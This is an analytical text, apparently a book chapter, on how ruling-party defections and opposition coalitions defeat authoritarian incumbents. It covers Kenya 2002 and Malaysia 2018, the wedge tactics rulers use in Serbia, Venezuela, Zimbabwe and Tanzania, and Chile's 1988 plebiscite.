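An opposition can also grow through elite defection, in which senior members of the ruling party or the state leave and join or found an opposition force, as Niasse did in Senegal before the 2000 election. Defectors were even more important in the coalitions that beat KANU in Kenya in 2002 and Barisan Nasional in Malaysia in 2018. Both victories are standard examples of what a united opposition can do, but both also followed a split in the ruling party.

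### Why insiders leave

A minister who stays loyal does well if the ruler wins and may get nothing if the ruler loses. A minister who leaves can hope for a post if the opposition wins, but risks punishment if it doesn't. Leaving is the better gamble when

*q* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × (*L* + *c*)

*q* is the chance that the opposition wins, *W* is the value of a post in its government, *L* is the value of staying with a ruler who survives, and *c* is the harm done by the punishment. If, using invented numbers, *W* is 40, *L* is 60 and *c* is 20, the minister should leave only if the opposition has more than a 67 percent chance of winning.

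Suppose the ruler chooses someone else as successor, and the minister's prospects in the party fall from 60 points to 20. A chance just above 50 percent is then enough. Succession is dangerous for ruling parties because choosing one heir disappoints all the other contenders. In *Beyond Patronage*, Levitsky and Way (2012) argue that jobs and spoils keep politicians loyal in normal times but often fail in a crisis. Their examples of mass defection from patronage-based parties include Zambia in 1990–91, Senegal in 2000 and Kenya in 2002. In a passage that Blattman quotes in *How do autocrats hold onto power*, they contrast Kenya and Zambia with Mozambique and Zimbabwe, where the ruling parties had come to power through violent struggle and stayed intact.

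Economic decline is another reason to leave the ruling party. Reuter and Gandhi (2010), in *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties*, studied non-democratic regimes that rule through a dominant party and hold multiparty elections, a wider category than the hegemonic regimes described earlier. They found that defections became more likely as income declined, and that ruling coalitions were most vulnerable when an election coincided with a bad economy. Economic decline raises *q* in the inequality because, in their explanation, it gives an ambitious insider a platform for a campaign against the ruler.

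A poor economy could also drive insiders out by leaving the party with fewer favours to distribute, which lowers *L*. This explanation is closer to Greene's account of Mexico. The two explanations are hard to separate, but a shortage of favours should make insiders unhappy in any year, while a campaign platform is useful mainly at an election.

### What insiders learn from an election

Insiders may also leave because they discover that the ruler is weaker than they thought. Few people in an authoritarian regime have reason to say openly what they think of the government, so even ministers can misjudge its support. In *Information, Elections, and Political Change*, Pop-Eleches and Robertson (2015) argue that elections expose such misjudgements in stages. A government can easily bar its known opponents from the ballot but has more trouble predicting which loyal politicians will turn against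 it. The campaign then shows how large a crowd each side can draw and how nervous the ruler is. Finally, the results show whether local officials can still deliver or falsify votes.

Pop-Eleches and Robertson tested this on countries with more than 500,000 people between 1992 and 2008. They counted a country as liberalizing or deliberalizing if its scores on two separate indices of democracy moved clearly in the same direction at about the same time. In a year without an election, the chance of liberalization was 0.9 percent and the chance of deliberalization was 2 percent. In an election year, both were about 3.1 percent. Of the 788 elections in the data, 87 percent came with no shift in either direction.

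Opinion polls made a larger difference. Where published polls showed support for the opposition, the chance of liberalization was 6.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent where there were no polls. The chance of deliberalization was also higher, at 3.0 percent compared with 1.2 percent. Where polls favoured the ruler, there was almost no change of either kind. Polls that favour the opposition can therefore lead to either liberalization or a crackdown, so an insider who defects because of one is taking a risk.

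The study measures changes of regime rather than defections, so it supports the argument about insiders only indirectly. A deep crisis could also cause both the bad polls and the political change. But the results don't fit well with the simpler explanation that rulers liberalize when they are weak and crack down when they are strong, because polls favouring the opposition preceded both liberalization and crackdowns.

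### What defectors bring and what they cost

Defectors can bring voters who would never have followed an established opposition leader, especially if they speak for a region or an ethnic group. They may also bring donors, local organisers and experience of running a government, and they can reassure officials. Pop-Eleches and Robertson note that challengers have to persuade the security forces that they are not too threatening, which is presumably easier for someone who used to be their minister.

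The opposition may have good reasons to distrust defectors. Some helped repress the people whose votes they now want. Viktor Yushchenko, a former prime minister of Ukraine, had been complicit in repressing earlier protests. According to Pop-Eleches and Robertson, his poisoning during the 2004 campaign helped establish his credentials with the opposition.

Distrust of a defector can cancel out the electoral benefit. In the earlier calculation, a party leader multiplied the chance of victory, *p*, by the chance that a partner would keep a promise, *k*. If a defector raises *p* from 40 to 60 percent but the other leaders' distrust lowers *k* from 60 to 40 percent, the product stays at 24 percent, and the alliance is no more attractive to its junior partners than before. A popular defector can avoid this problem by building a new party instead of joining an alliance, as Péter Magyar did in Hungary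 after breaking with Orbán's party, Fidesz.

### Kenya 2002: the fight over Moi's succession

The constitution barred Moi from another term. In March 2002, KANU absorbed a rival, Odinga's National Development Party, and Odinga became KANU's secretary general. The Kenyan political scientist Asingo (2013) argues in *Opposition Coalitions and the Democratic Ouster of Dominant African Parties* that Moi wanted to contain Odinga and win his supporters for KANU, while Odinga hoped to become president.

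The merger alarmed the parties that remained in opposition. Kibaki allied with Michael Kijana Wamalwa and Charity Ngilu, who had each won about 8 percent of the vote in 1997. The alliance eventually became the National Alliance Party of Kenya (NAK). Three of Moi's four main rivals from 1997 were already working together before KANU split, and the fourth was inside the ruling party.

By July, Moi had settled on Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor. Kenyatta was the son of the country's first president but had little political standing of his own. He had failed to win a parliamentary seat in 1997, and Moi had since brought him into parliament and the cabinet. Asingo argues that Moi had spent 24 years preventing anyone in KANU from building a national following and believed he could persuade Kenyans to accept whomever he chose.

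Several senior politicians refused to accept Kenyatta. Odinga, Vice-President George Saitoti, Kalonzo Musyoka and others organised a faction inside KANU called the Rainbow Alliance. Moi dismissed Saitoti and several other ministers. After Kenyatta won the nomination, the rebels left KANU and took over a small organisation, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP).

The rebels and NAK still needed a joint candidate. On 14 October, at a huge rally in Nairobi, Odinga declared "Kibaki tosha", Swahili for "Kibaki is enough". He had run against Kibaki in 1997 and had as good a claim as anyone to lead the LDP's side of the alliance, so his endorsement largely settled the choice. NAK and the LDP completed their agreement later that month and became the National Rainbow Coalition (NARC). The Carter Center, an American organisation that sent observers, reported in *Observing the 2002 Kenya Elections* (2003)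 that the coalition had 14 parties and two pressure groups.

Choosing parliamentary candidates was much harder than choosing a presidential one. NARC gave the job to an 18-member board drawn from its parties, but the primaries were disorderly. In one district, NARC supporters fought riot police after officials accepted a rival who had failed to win the party's nomination. Kibaki was badly hurt in a car crash on 3 December, but a poll conducted early that month put him at nearly 70 percent.

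Kenyans voted on 27 December. Kibaki won 62.2 percent to Kenyatta's 31.3 and passed the required 25 percent in all eight provinces. NARC took 125 of the 210 elected seats and KANU 64. Kenyatta conceded two days later.

### Unity or the split?

Asingo tested the view, shared by Howard and Roessler, that opposition unity won the 2002 election. He estimated what would have happened if Kenyans had followed their leaders exactly. He took each candidate's share of the 1997 vote in every province and applied it to the number of votes cast there in 2002. He assumed that Kenyatta would inherit Moi's voters, Kibaki would inherit Wamalwa's and Ngilu's, and Odinga could take his own to whichever side he joined. Because Kenyatta and Kibaki both came from Central province, Asingo split its votes equally between them.

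The first and third rows of the table are Asingo's projections. The second, in which Odinga leaves KANU but runs for himself, follows from the same figures.

| | Kenyatta | Kibaki | Odinga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odinga stays in KANU | 57.8% | 41.0% | – |
| Odinga leaves and runs alone | 47.4% | 41.0% | about 10% |
| Odinga leaves and backs Kibaki | 47.4% | 51.6% | – |
| Actual result | 31.3% | 62.2% | – |

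On these assumptions, the alliance of Kibaki, Wamalwa and Ngilu would have lost to a united KANU by almost 17 points. It would also have lost if KANU had split but Odinga had run separately. Kibaki needed both the split and the agreement with Odinga, and even then he would have won by only 4.2 points. Asingo thinks a ruling party could have overcome that lead by stuffing ballot boxes.

The projection depends heavily on Central province. Asingo writes that Kibaki would have lost to a united KANU even with every vote there, but by the article's own figures, he would have won by about 31,500 votes, or half a percentage point. Such a sweep was unlikely. If Kibaki had received his actual 69 percent of the Central vote, a united KANU would have won nationally by about 10 points.

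Kibaki won by 31 points instead of the projected 4. Odinga's move accounts for 21 points of the swing between the first projection and the actual result, but neither Odinga nor the alliance explains the remaining points, nearly 27 in all. In Coast province, Kibaki won 62.8 percent instead of the projected 31.0, even though no important local politician had joined the coalition. In Western province he won 76.3 percent, although Wamalwa had won only 49.4 percent there when he ran himself in 1997. Nairobi voted almost exactly as projected.

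Many of Moi's voters evidently did not want Kenyatta. Even in Rift Valley, Moi's home province, KANU's share was 16 points lower than in 1997, and turnout fell more there than anywhere else. If these voters would have abandoned Kenyatta anyway, Kibaki may not have needed Odinga. If 10 points of Kibaki's vote had gone to Kenyatta instead, Kibaki would still have won by about 52 to 41 percent. But that calculation assumes everyone else would have voted the same way without the walkout, the rally and the polls that followed. Some voters in Coast and Western may have abandoned KANU because they expected it to lose.

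Asingo also finds that poorer constituencies gave Kenyatta fewer votes in Western, Central and Eastern provinces. In Eastern, a poverty rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with a KANU share about 9.5 points lower. But there was no clear relationship in Coast, where the unexplained swing was largest. The analysis compares constituencies in a single year, so it can't establish that poverty turned voters against KANU after 1997. Voters in poor areas may have disliked the party before then.

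The split in KANU contributed less to NARC's parliamentary victory than the LDP's seat count suggests. The LDP, made up of former KANU members, won 59 of NARC's 125 seats, but NARC's total included all 21 seats in the Luo region, which Odinga's party had dominated before it joined KANU.

The order of events makes it even harder to separate the effect of opposition unity from that of the ruling party's split. Kibaki's alliance existed before the walkout, so the rebels could join it. In the inequality, an alliance that already had 41 percent gave them a much higher *q* than four quarrelling parties would have. Their arrival then made the alliance strong enough to attract others. This resembles van de Walle's tipping game, except that some of the players were in the government when it began.

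### Malaysia 2018: Mahathir against his old party

The split in Malaysia's ruling party began with a financial scandal at 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state investment fund that Prime Minister Najib Razak had set up in 2009. In July 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that investigators had traced almost $700 million to what they believed were Najib's personal bank accounts. Najib denied taking money for personal gain. He dismissed his deputy, Muhyiddin Yassin, who had criticised his handling of the affair, and replaced the attorney general. A year later, US prosecutors alleged that people connected with the fund had stolen more than $3.5 billion.

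Mahathir Mohamad had been prime minister from 1981 to 2003 and still had a large following in the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), the main party in Barisan Nasional. He first tried to bring Najib down from within. When that failed, he left UMNO in February 2016, shortly after its politicians in his home state of Kedah had forced out his son as chief minister. UMNO expelled Muhyiddin a few months later, and the two men founded BERSATU. Neither had much left to lose, so *L* in the inequality was close to zero for both. Mahathir was 90 and retired, and Muhyiddin had already lost his post and any prospect of succeeding Najib.

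Mahathir needed allies with an organisation, and the most important was Anwar Ibrahim. Anwar had been Mahathir's deputy until Mahathir dismissed him in 1998. Courts then jailed Anwar for corruption and sodomy in trials that human rights groups condemned as political. He left prison in 2004 and built the People's Justice Party (PKR) into a major opposition force, but returned to prison in 2015, under Najib, after a second sodomy conviction. Leaders of the DAP also had a grievance against Mahathir, whose government had detained several of them without trial in 1987.

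In September 2016, Mahathir went to a Kuala Lumpur courthouse where Anwar was challenging a new security law. The two men met for the first time in 18 years and shook hands in front of photographers. BERSATU joined PKR, the DAP and AMANAH in the Pakatan Harapan alliance in March 2017.

The alliance announced its main bargain in January 2018. Mahathir would be prime minister and Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah Wan Ismail, his deputy. The new government would seek a royal pardon for Anwar, who would later take over as prime minister. The parties also divided the 165 constituencies of peninsular Malaysia. BERSATU received 52, more than any of its partners, although it had never fought a general election.

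Anwar's supporters had good reason to doubt a promise from Mahathir. Parliamentary government gave them some protection, since BERSATU was unlikely to win a majority by itself. The bargain also ruled out a DAP prime minister, a prospect that had put off many BERSATU supporters in Gandhi and Ong's survey. Mahathir had led the Malay establishment for more than two decades, so UMNO could not easily portray him as a threat to Malays.

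### A wider alliance lost and a narrower one won

PAS, still outside the alliance, ran candidates in most constituencies, so many seats had at least three serious contenders. Most forecasters expected this to help the government, and most expected Najib to win. But on 9 May 2018, Barisan Nasional lost power for the first time since independence in 1957. The table compares the result with that of 2013, when PAS had been part of the main opposition alliance.

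| | Votes, 2013 | Seats, 2013 | Votes, 2018 | Seats, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barisan Nasional | 47.4% | 133 | 33.8% | 79 |
| Main opposition alliance | 50.9% | 89 | 45.6% | 113 |
| PAS, outside the alliance | – | – | 16.9% | 18 |
| Warisan | – | – | 2.3% | 8 |

Warisan was a new party in the eastern state of Sabah, founded by another former UMNO minister, Shafie Apdal, and allied with Pakatan Harapan. Even with Warisan's votes, the winning side had a smaller share in 2018 than the losing opposition had in 2013. But the government's share fell by almost 14 points, to 34 percent. In 2013, Barisan Nasional had turned 47 percent of the vote into 60 percent of the seats, because rural constituencies that favoured it had far fewer voters than urban ones. In 2018, that advantage was not enough to preserve its majority.

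PAS may have taken as many votes from the government as from Pakatan Harapan, although it looked like a spoiler, a party whose main effect is to take votes from the leading challenger. Suppose Pakatan Harapan won a constituency with 40 percent of the vote, while Barisan Nasional had 35 and PAS 25. If PAS had not stood, Barisan Nasional would have needed more than 60 percent of PAS's voters to win. That is plausible in a conservative Malay area, where many PAS voters disliked the DAP more than they disliked UMNO. An alliance with PAS might therefore have lost Pakatan Harapan some of its own voters without gaining all of PAS's. Adding the two parties' national shares to get 62.5 percent assumes that all their voters would have supported the alliance, and adding up the votes of Moi's rivals in Kenya makes the same assumption.

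How much Mahathir contributed is uncertain. BERSATU won only 13 of the 52 peninsular seats it contested, while its three partners won 100 between them. But he probably helped those partners too, by making Malay voters more comfortable with the whole alliance. The opposition also formed new state governments in Kedah, his home state, and in Johor, where UMNO was founded and Muhyiddin had been chief minister. Even without Mahathir, the scandal and an unpopular sales tax introduced in 2015 could have lost Najib votes in these states, but the opposition would have needed someone else to reassure voters leaving UMNO.

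Malaysia fits Reuter and Gandhi's explanation less neatly than Kenya does. Kenya's economy had barely grown for several years before the 2002 election, whereas Malaysia's grew by almost 6 percent in 2017. Mahathir and Muhyiddin left over a scandal and a power struggle, two years before the vote. Few people then thought Najib would lose, so the two were very unlikely to be responding to polls that predicted his defeat. The Kenyan rebels left about two months before the election, when they could see that KANU was in trouble. Still, many Malaysians did complain about the cost of living, and Reuter and Gandhi's finding is about probabilities, so one exception doesn't refute it.

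The coalitions also differed in that Odinga, a defector, stood aside for the opposition leader Kibaki, while the Malaysian opposition chose the defector Mahathir as its candidate for prime minister. Both men were candidates whom the ruling party's former voters could accept. Kibaki had been Moi's vice-president for ten years and came from the same ethnic group as Kenyatta, and Mahathir had led UMNO for 22 years.

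Kenya's 2002 election is a poor model for opposition parties that expect to win just by uniting. Asingo's projection suggests that a united opposition could have lost if KANU had kept Odinga, although Kenyatta's unpopularity makes that uncertain. Malaysia is stronger evidence that unity is not enough, because the opposition lost with PAS in 2013 and won without it in 2018. The alliance's breadth mattered less than which voters it could take from the government. Some agreement was still essential, because if Pakatan Harapan's four parties had run against one another, Barisan Nasional could have kept many of the 40 seats it lost to them, even with a third of the vote.

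## How rulers break up opposition coalitions

A ruler may be able to defeat a united opposition by removing only one important partner. A wedge tactic gives one part of the opposition a reason to break with another. In terms of the earlier inequality, it can make leaving the alliance more attractive, an opposition victory less likely or the partners' promises less believable.

Suppose an alliance has a 60 percent chance of winning. Its leader promises a junior partner posts worth 30 points, and there is an 80 percent chance that the leader would keep the promise after a win. Running alone is worth 8 points to the partner, as in the invented example of Kibaki and Odinga.

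| Ruler's move | Value of staying in the alliance | Value of leaving | Partner's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 8 | Stay |
| Offers the partner a post worth 15 | 14.4 | 15 | Leave |
| Bars the best candidate, halving the chance of victory | 7.2 | 8 | Leave |
| Stirs up distrust, halving the promise's reliability | 7.2 | 8 | Leave |

Each move also lets the ruler do less of the others. An offer has to be worth more than 14.4 points if the ruler does nothing else, but 10 points is enough if the ruler has already cut the alliance's chance of winning to 40 percent.

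### Offers of office

The easiest party to win over is often a small one whose votes the ruler needs. After Serbia's election of December 1993, Milošević's Socialists were three seats short of a majority in the 250-seat parliament. New Democracy, a minor member of the opposition alliance, had six deputies and agreed to support the government. International Crisis Group's *Sidelining Slobodan* (1999) recounts that the party backed the Socialists for about four years, until Milošević found other allies and no longer needed it.

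The next alliance, Zajedno ("Together"), was a greater threat. It united Vuk Drašković's Serbian Renewal Movement, Đinđić's Democratic Party and Vesna Pešić's small Civic Alliance. In November 1996 it lost the federal election but won local elections in Belgrade and more than a dozen other cities. Milošević annulled the local results, then accepted them in February 1997 after almost three months of protests. Belgrade's assembly elected Đinđić mayor on 21 February by 68 votes to 24, according to RFE/RL (1997).

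The partners had agreed that Đinđić's party would choose the mayor and Drašković's party would choose the candidate for president of Serbia. Đinđić therefore got what he was promised months before he had to support Drašković's party's candidate. When Drašković announced his own candidacy early, without consulting the others, Đinđić called for a wider coalition. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *After Triumph in Streets, Serb Opposition Crumbles*, that he had provoked the crisis because three parties alone had no chance of winning. *Coalition Fireworks* (Vasic, 1997) supported his claim, putting Zajedno about a million votes behind the Socialists on the federal results. But Drašković's party held half the places in the coalition, and newcomers friendly to Đinđić would have reduced that share.

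They also fought over the 22 federal seats that Zajedno had won. The journalist Milan Milosevic reported in *Divorce of the Unmarried* (1997) that Drašković's party had ended up with eight more seats than the coalition agreement gave it and refused to hand them over. By late June both sides were saying openly that the coalition was finished.

On 24 July, Milošević met Drašković and promised him access to state television and radio, according to Vreme's *Two Wasted Years* (1998), which summarises an analysis by Dušan Pavlović. In return, Drašković's party would take part in the September elections, which Đinđić and Pešić boycotted as unfair. Its participation made the vote look more legitimate. The Socialists won about 110 seats, Vojislav Šešelj's ultranationalist Radicals just over 80 and Drašković's party 45, according to *Coalition Government SPS-SPO?* (1997) by AIM, a network of independent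 journalists in the former Yugoslavia.

On 30 September, Drašković's party joined the Socialists and Radicals in voting Đinđić out as mayor. The same three parties then dismissed the managers of Studio B, the city's television station, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists. Salon (1999) reported that a spokesman for Drašković's party justified Đinđić's removal as retaliation for sabotaging the presidential bid.

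### Drašković's road into the government

Milošević lacked a majority and needed Drašković's support. AIM's *Serbia Ruled by Silent Coalition of SPO and SPS* (1998) describes how Drašković's deputies kept the Socialists in power in Serbia, while Socialist deputies kept his party in power in Belgrade. The Socialists accepted a city tax that paid for Belgrade's water, buses and rubbish collection, and Drašković's party allowed the national budget to pass.

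In March 1998, the Socialists offered Drašković's party a third of the ministries and the chair of state television's board, according to well-informed sources cited in Milan Milosevic's *A Right Turn* (1998). Drašković withdrew at the last minute, and the Socialists gave 15 government posts to the Radicals instead. Because Milošević had two possible partners, he did not depend on either one.

Milošević made a new offer in January 1999, when Western governments were pressing him over the conflict in Kosovo. Drašković became a federal deputy prime minister in charge of international relations, and three colleagues joined the cabinet with him. The Irish Times' *Jailed protest leader joins Milosevic cabinet* quotes Drašković as saying that his party was entering the government to speed up change and reconcile the country with the outside world. IWPR's *Seselj's Revenge* argues that Milošević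 wanted a former protest leader in the government so that the West would find his offers on Kosovo more credible. That purpose disappeared once NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March. Drašković said on television that the country could not defeat NATO, and the prime minister dismissed him on 28 April.

Drašković lasted about three months in office. Rulers, like allies, cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, and an alliance can use such examples to warn wavering partners. Members can also desert a leader who accepts an offer. In the city of Niš, some of Drašković's local politicians formed a breakaway group because he was, in the words of AIM's *Together Coalition in Nis Shaken Up*, "scheming with the Socialists". The split did not reunite the coalition.

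### Did Milošević break up Zajedno?

The order of events suggests that Milošević exploited the split more than he caused it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Another Communist Star Falls in E. Europe* reports that Zajedno's leaders were already fighting in February over who would run Studio B. Milošević made his deal with Drašković five months later. Refworld's *Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (1998) says the leaders' personal rivalry dated from the coalition's creation and that the parties agreed on little except removing Milošević.

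AIM's *Quarrel Among Leaders* reported in April 1997 that Socialists regarded Zajedno's collapse as their only real advantage in the coming elections. This gave Milošević a motive to split the coalition, but it does not show that he started the quarrel. Vreme reports that he also met Đinđić secretly on 10 January, without reaching an agreement. He may have made an earlier deal with Drašković that stayed secret, but the known disputes over leadership, seats and new members are enough to explain the break.

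Milošević made the break more damaging. If Drašković had joined the boycott, no major Zajedno party would have taken part in the September vote. Drašković also needed Socialist support to govern Belgrade without Đinđić. Zajedno would probably have split without Milošević's involvement, but it might not have lost the capital so quickly.

### Giving a party to its dissidents

A ruler can also use the courts to take over a party. The party's name and symbols attract voters who may not follow disputes among its leaders, so whoever controls the name and symbols can divide the party's support. A joint list with allied parties may also depend on an agreement that the new leaders can cancel.

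Venezuela's Supreme Court replaced the leaders of three large opposition parties before the legislative election of December 2020. On 15 June, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, it suspended the leaders of Acción Democrática and let a new board use the party's ballot card, logo and colours. The new leader, Bernabé Gutiérrez, was the brother of a newly appointed election official. The next day the court put José Brito in charge of Primero Justicia, which had expelled him in December 2019. In July it put another lawmaker, José Gregorio Noriega, in charge of Voluntad Popular, the party of the opposition leader Juan Guaidó.

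The court said that the leaders of the first two parties had broken party rules on internal elections and denied members their rights. Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela Rulings Threaten Free and Fair Elections* (2020) notes that some party members had made such complaints, but that the two rulings used almost identical language. According to AP (2020), the parties had earlier expelled the men who took over, accusing them of taking bribes to support the government, which the men denied. The complaints may have been real, but only the court could give a losing faction legal control of the party. Voluntad Popular responded by refusing to endorse the election, but this could not stop the new leaders from using its name.

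In Zimbabwe, the ruling Zanu-PF missed a two-thirds majority in parliament in August 2023. That October, Sengezo Tshabangu wrote to the Speaker as interim secretary-general of the main opposition party, the Citizens Coalition for Change (CCC), saying that 15 of its members of parliament no longer belonged to the party. Under the constitution, members who leave the party they belonged to when elected lose their seats. The Speaker, a Zanu-PF politician, declared the seats vacant. Tshabangu recalled 13 more members and five senators in November, according to Pindula's *Tshabangu Recalls 13 CCC MPs, 5 Senators* (2023).

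A court then barred the recalled members from running for the CCC in the by-elections. International IDEA's *Zimbabwe* (2024) reports that the CCC's founder, Nelson Chamisa, left the party in January 2024. In February, Zanu-PF reached a two-thirds majority, which let it amend the constitution.

Tshabangu said the recalls had nothing to do with Zanu-PF and were part of an internal fight against Chamisa's "dictatorship". Regional ties give his account some support. Fourteen of the first 15 members recalled came from Bulawayo and the two Matabeleland provinces, ZimLive reported, and Tshabangu had chaired an earlier opposition party in Matabeleland North. But even if he acted for his own reasons, he needed the Speaker to accept his letter.

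The CCC had tried to prevent this. According to OpenParly's *We did not recall an member, we dont know Sengezo Tshabangu*, its chief whip told parliament that the party had no secretary-general and had informed the Speaker on 11 September that all its correspondence would come through Chamisa's office. The Speaker told the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) that Tshabangu's letter had arrived before Chamisa's, though he and the chief whip may have meant different letters from Chamisa.

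Starting a new party had worked better, at least for a time. Prince Dubeko Sibanda lost his seat through a recall in 2020, won it back for the newly formed CCC in 2022 and kept it in 2023, but lost it again when Tshabangu recalled him. Clear party rules might have made Tshabangu's claim harder to accept, but Venezuela's judges cited alleged breaches of party rules to justify intervening.

### Spoilers and late changes in the rules

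A ruler can secretly sponsor a spoiler instead of buying an established party. If an opposition candidate would win a seat by 52 percent to 48, a second candidate who takes 5 points of the opposition vote gives the seat to the ruling party. Sponsorship is hard to prove, because minor candidates often have their own reasons to run. The Zimbabwean news site CITE reported that before the country's 2023 election, Tshabangu allegedly signed the nomination papers that left some constituencies with two CCC candidates. Two candidates would have split the party's vote, whoever was behind the nominations. An opposition can reduce the danger by registering the people authorised to sign nominations well in advance, though the CCC's experience with the Speaker suggests officials may ignore such notices.

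Late changes to electoral rules can divide partners who want different offices. In the summer of 1997, Serbia's Socialists passed electoral laws that helped them win seats in parliament. Đinđić, who hoped to become prime minister, had good reason to object, but Drašković wanted the presidency and, in Pavlović's account, reacted mildly. Pešić and Vojislav Koštunica were already drafting minimum conditions for taking part in the elections, a standard way for parties to agree on a response in advance. Drašković refused to look at the draft. Senegal's opposition had more success in 2011, when mass protests stopped Wade from lowering the threshold for a first-round victory.

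### Barring the joint candidate

Removing a candidate lowers an alliance's chance of winning and reopens the question of who should lead it. It also forces the remaining parties to choose between a boycott and an unfair contest.

Tanzania's authorities removed both main challengers to President Samia Suluhu Hassan before the election of October 2025. In April, prosecutors charged Tundu Lissu, leader of the largest opposition party, Chadema, with treason. Days later, the electoral commission disqualified Chadema because it had not signed a code of conduct, as Reuters reported in *Tanzania's top opposition party disqualified from polls, election commission says* (2025). Chadema had already threatened to boycott the election unless the government reformed the commission.

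Another party, ACT-Wazalendo, chose to compete. Its candidate, Luhaga Mpina, was a former minister who had left the ruling party only in August, according to Semafor's *Major Tanzanian opposition candidate barred from presidential elections* (2025). Later that month the commission barred him too, citing irregularities in his nomination. It approved 17 candidates, including Hassan, but none from the two main opposition parties. Hassan officially won 98 percent of the vote.

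The exclusions in Tanzania removed the candidates around whom voters could have united. Chadema and ACT-Wazalendo had chosen different strategies, so there was no joint candidacy to break up. Senegal's opposition overcame a similar exclusion in 2024 by running Faye in Sonko's place. Chadema could not name a substitute because the commission had disqualified the party itself, and ACT-Wazalendo's legal challenge did not get Mpina on the ballot. Cambodia's Supreme Court also excluded a whole party when it dissolved the main opposition party in 2017. Turkey's authorities jailed a single rival, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in 2025.

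### Making one partner unacceptable

Rulers aim appeals to ethnic, religious or national identity at voters more than at party leaders. A ruler who convinces one partner's supporters that the other is dangerous makes the alliance less likely to win, even if its leaders trust each other. In Gandhi and Ong's Malaysian experiment, BERSATU supporters' reaction to a possible DAP prime minister revealed a fear that government propaganda could exploit, though the experiment did not test such propaganda. The alliance countered this fear by promising to make Mahathir prime minister. In Turkey's 2023 campaign, the government used the opposition's Kurdish support to appeal to similar fears.

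Disputes over identity can also divide an alliance without the ruler's help. Drašković used rallies to honour the commander of the Chetniks, royalist fighters of the Second World War, some of whom had collaborated with the Nazis. Đinđić considered this a losing strategy. Drašković's supporters replied that his views were already public when the partners signed their agreement.

### Does repression divide or unite?

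*Contesting Autocracy* (Jiménez 2021) argues that the effect of repression on opposition coalitions depends on how severe it is. When repression is mild, each party can survive alone and has little reason to make concessions to the others. When it is moderate, parties feel threatened but can still hope to win, so they form alliances with joint candidates and rules for settling disputes. When it is severe, open cooperation can lead to prison or exile, so some politicians withdraw or accept the ruler's offers, while others cooperate in secret.

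Jiménez bases this argument on Venezuela from 1999 to 2018, using archives and 129 interviews with party leaders, journalists, academics and people who had left the regime. Opposition parties cooperated mostly informally until about 2005, then formally from 2006 to 2015 as repression increased. From 2016, when repression became severe, they cooperated mostly informally or in secret. The sequence fits the argument, but Jiménez used the same case to develop it, and other conditions also changed during those years. In 1999, for example, the traditional parties were so discredited that they could hardly have led a strong alliance.

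Feldman and McCoy's data support only the first half of the pattern. Full coalitions were more common where press freedom was worse, with no sign that they became less common in the worst group. However, press freedom is only one aspect of repression, and the worst group may include both Jiménez's intermediate and severe levels.

Whom a ruler represses probably matters as much as how severely. Repression that threatens every opposition party gives them a common interest, but a party that is spared has something to lose by helping the others. In Serbia in 1997, state television gave Drašković airtime while riot police beat back crowds protesting Đinđić's removal.

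## Chile 1988 and the independent vote count

In October 1988, General Augusto Pinochet asked Chilean voters for eight more years as president. The opposition alliance had no candidate, so he could not split it by barring one. A majority voted No. Pinochet tried to overturn the result, but the other members of his junta refused to help, and two independent counts had already shown that he had lost.

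Pinochet had ruled since the September 1973 coup against Salvador Allende, an elected Socialist president. Chile was a military dictatorship without multiparty elections, so it was not an electoral authoritarian regime. But the constitution Pinochet had pushed through in 1980 gave him an eight-year presidential term and then required a plebiscite. The junta, in which the army, navy, air force and national police each had a seat, would name one candidate, and voters would answer Yes or No. If No won, the country would hold competitive elections for president and parliament the following year.

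### Agreeing to take part

The plebiscite made the opposition's bargain much easier. Nobody could run against Pinochet, so party leaders gave up almost nothing by standing aside, and *a* in the earlier inequality was close to zero. The parties still faced the commitment problem, but they could put it off until they chose a presidential candidate in 1989, when victory would look far more likely.

The opposition parties had to agree on whether to take part in the plebiscite, and they had little reason to trust each other. The Christian Democrats had opposed Allende's government and the Socialists had belonged to it, and each blamed the other for the crisis that ended in the coup. In 1985, with the backing of the archbishop of Santiago, 11 parties from the centre-right to the centre-left signed a National Accord that demanded direct presidential elections instead of the plebiscite. The junta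 ignored it. Many opposition politicians feared that taking part would legitimise Pinochet's constitution and, if he won, another eight years of his rule. Merloe writes in *Standing with Democracy over Military Dictatorship* that the parties were still sharply divided over this in April 1987. Merloe advises the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supported the opposition, and so has an interest in its success.

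The parties gave up their demand for free elections only in early 1988. On 2 February they announced the Concertación, a coalition for the No. *Oscars* (Kornbluh 2013), a collection of declassified American documents, lists 14 members, while Merloe counts 16. *El efecto de las predisposiciones políticas y las condiciones sociales* (Morales and Rubilar 2017) describes the coalition as a reconciliation of the Socialists and Christian Democrats that left out the Communists. The far left eventually backed the No from outside the coalition, or at least avoided provoking the junta before the vote.

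A partial boycott could have let Pinochet win. The No side received 3,967,579 votes and the Yes side 3,119,110, so Yes would have won if just over 21 percent of No voters had stayed at home.

### Registering the voters

The government opened new electoral registers in February 1987. By some estimates, nearly half of the electorate had never had a chance to vote, and many people were afraid to sign up. The Committee for Free Elections, formed by parties, unions and civic groups, went door to door, as did volunteers from a Catholic campaign. The junta was registering its own supporters at the same time. By the end, more than 92 percent of eligible Chileans were on the rolls.

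Past repression does not seem to have kept opponents away from the polls. Bautista, González and colleagues compared counties near and far from military bases that predated the coup in *The Geography of Repression and Opposition to Autocracy*. The location of the bases was unrelated to earlier election results, but the regime killed more people near them. Residents of counties near the bases registered and voted No at higher rates. Repression there probably created opponents who were still willing to act once they had a secret ballot, though the study cannot show what would have happened if the killings had continued until polling day.

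### Fifteen minutes of television

For 27 days in September and early October, state television gave each side 15 minutes of free airtime a day. The opposition's broadcasts aired at about 11 p.m. The Yes campaign warned of a return to the disorder of the Allende years and the loss of economic gains made under military rule. The opposition's polling had found that voters needed reassurance on both points, so its broadcasts did not dwell on the regime's crimes. They used a rainbow to represent the allied parties, cheerful songs, and the slogan "Chile, joy is coming".

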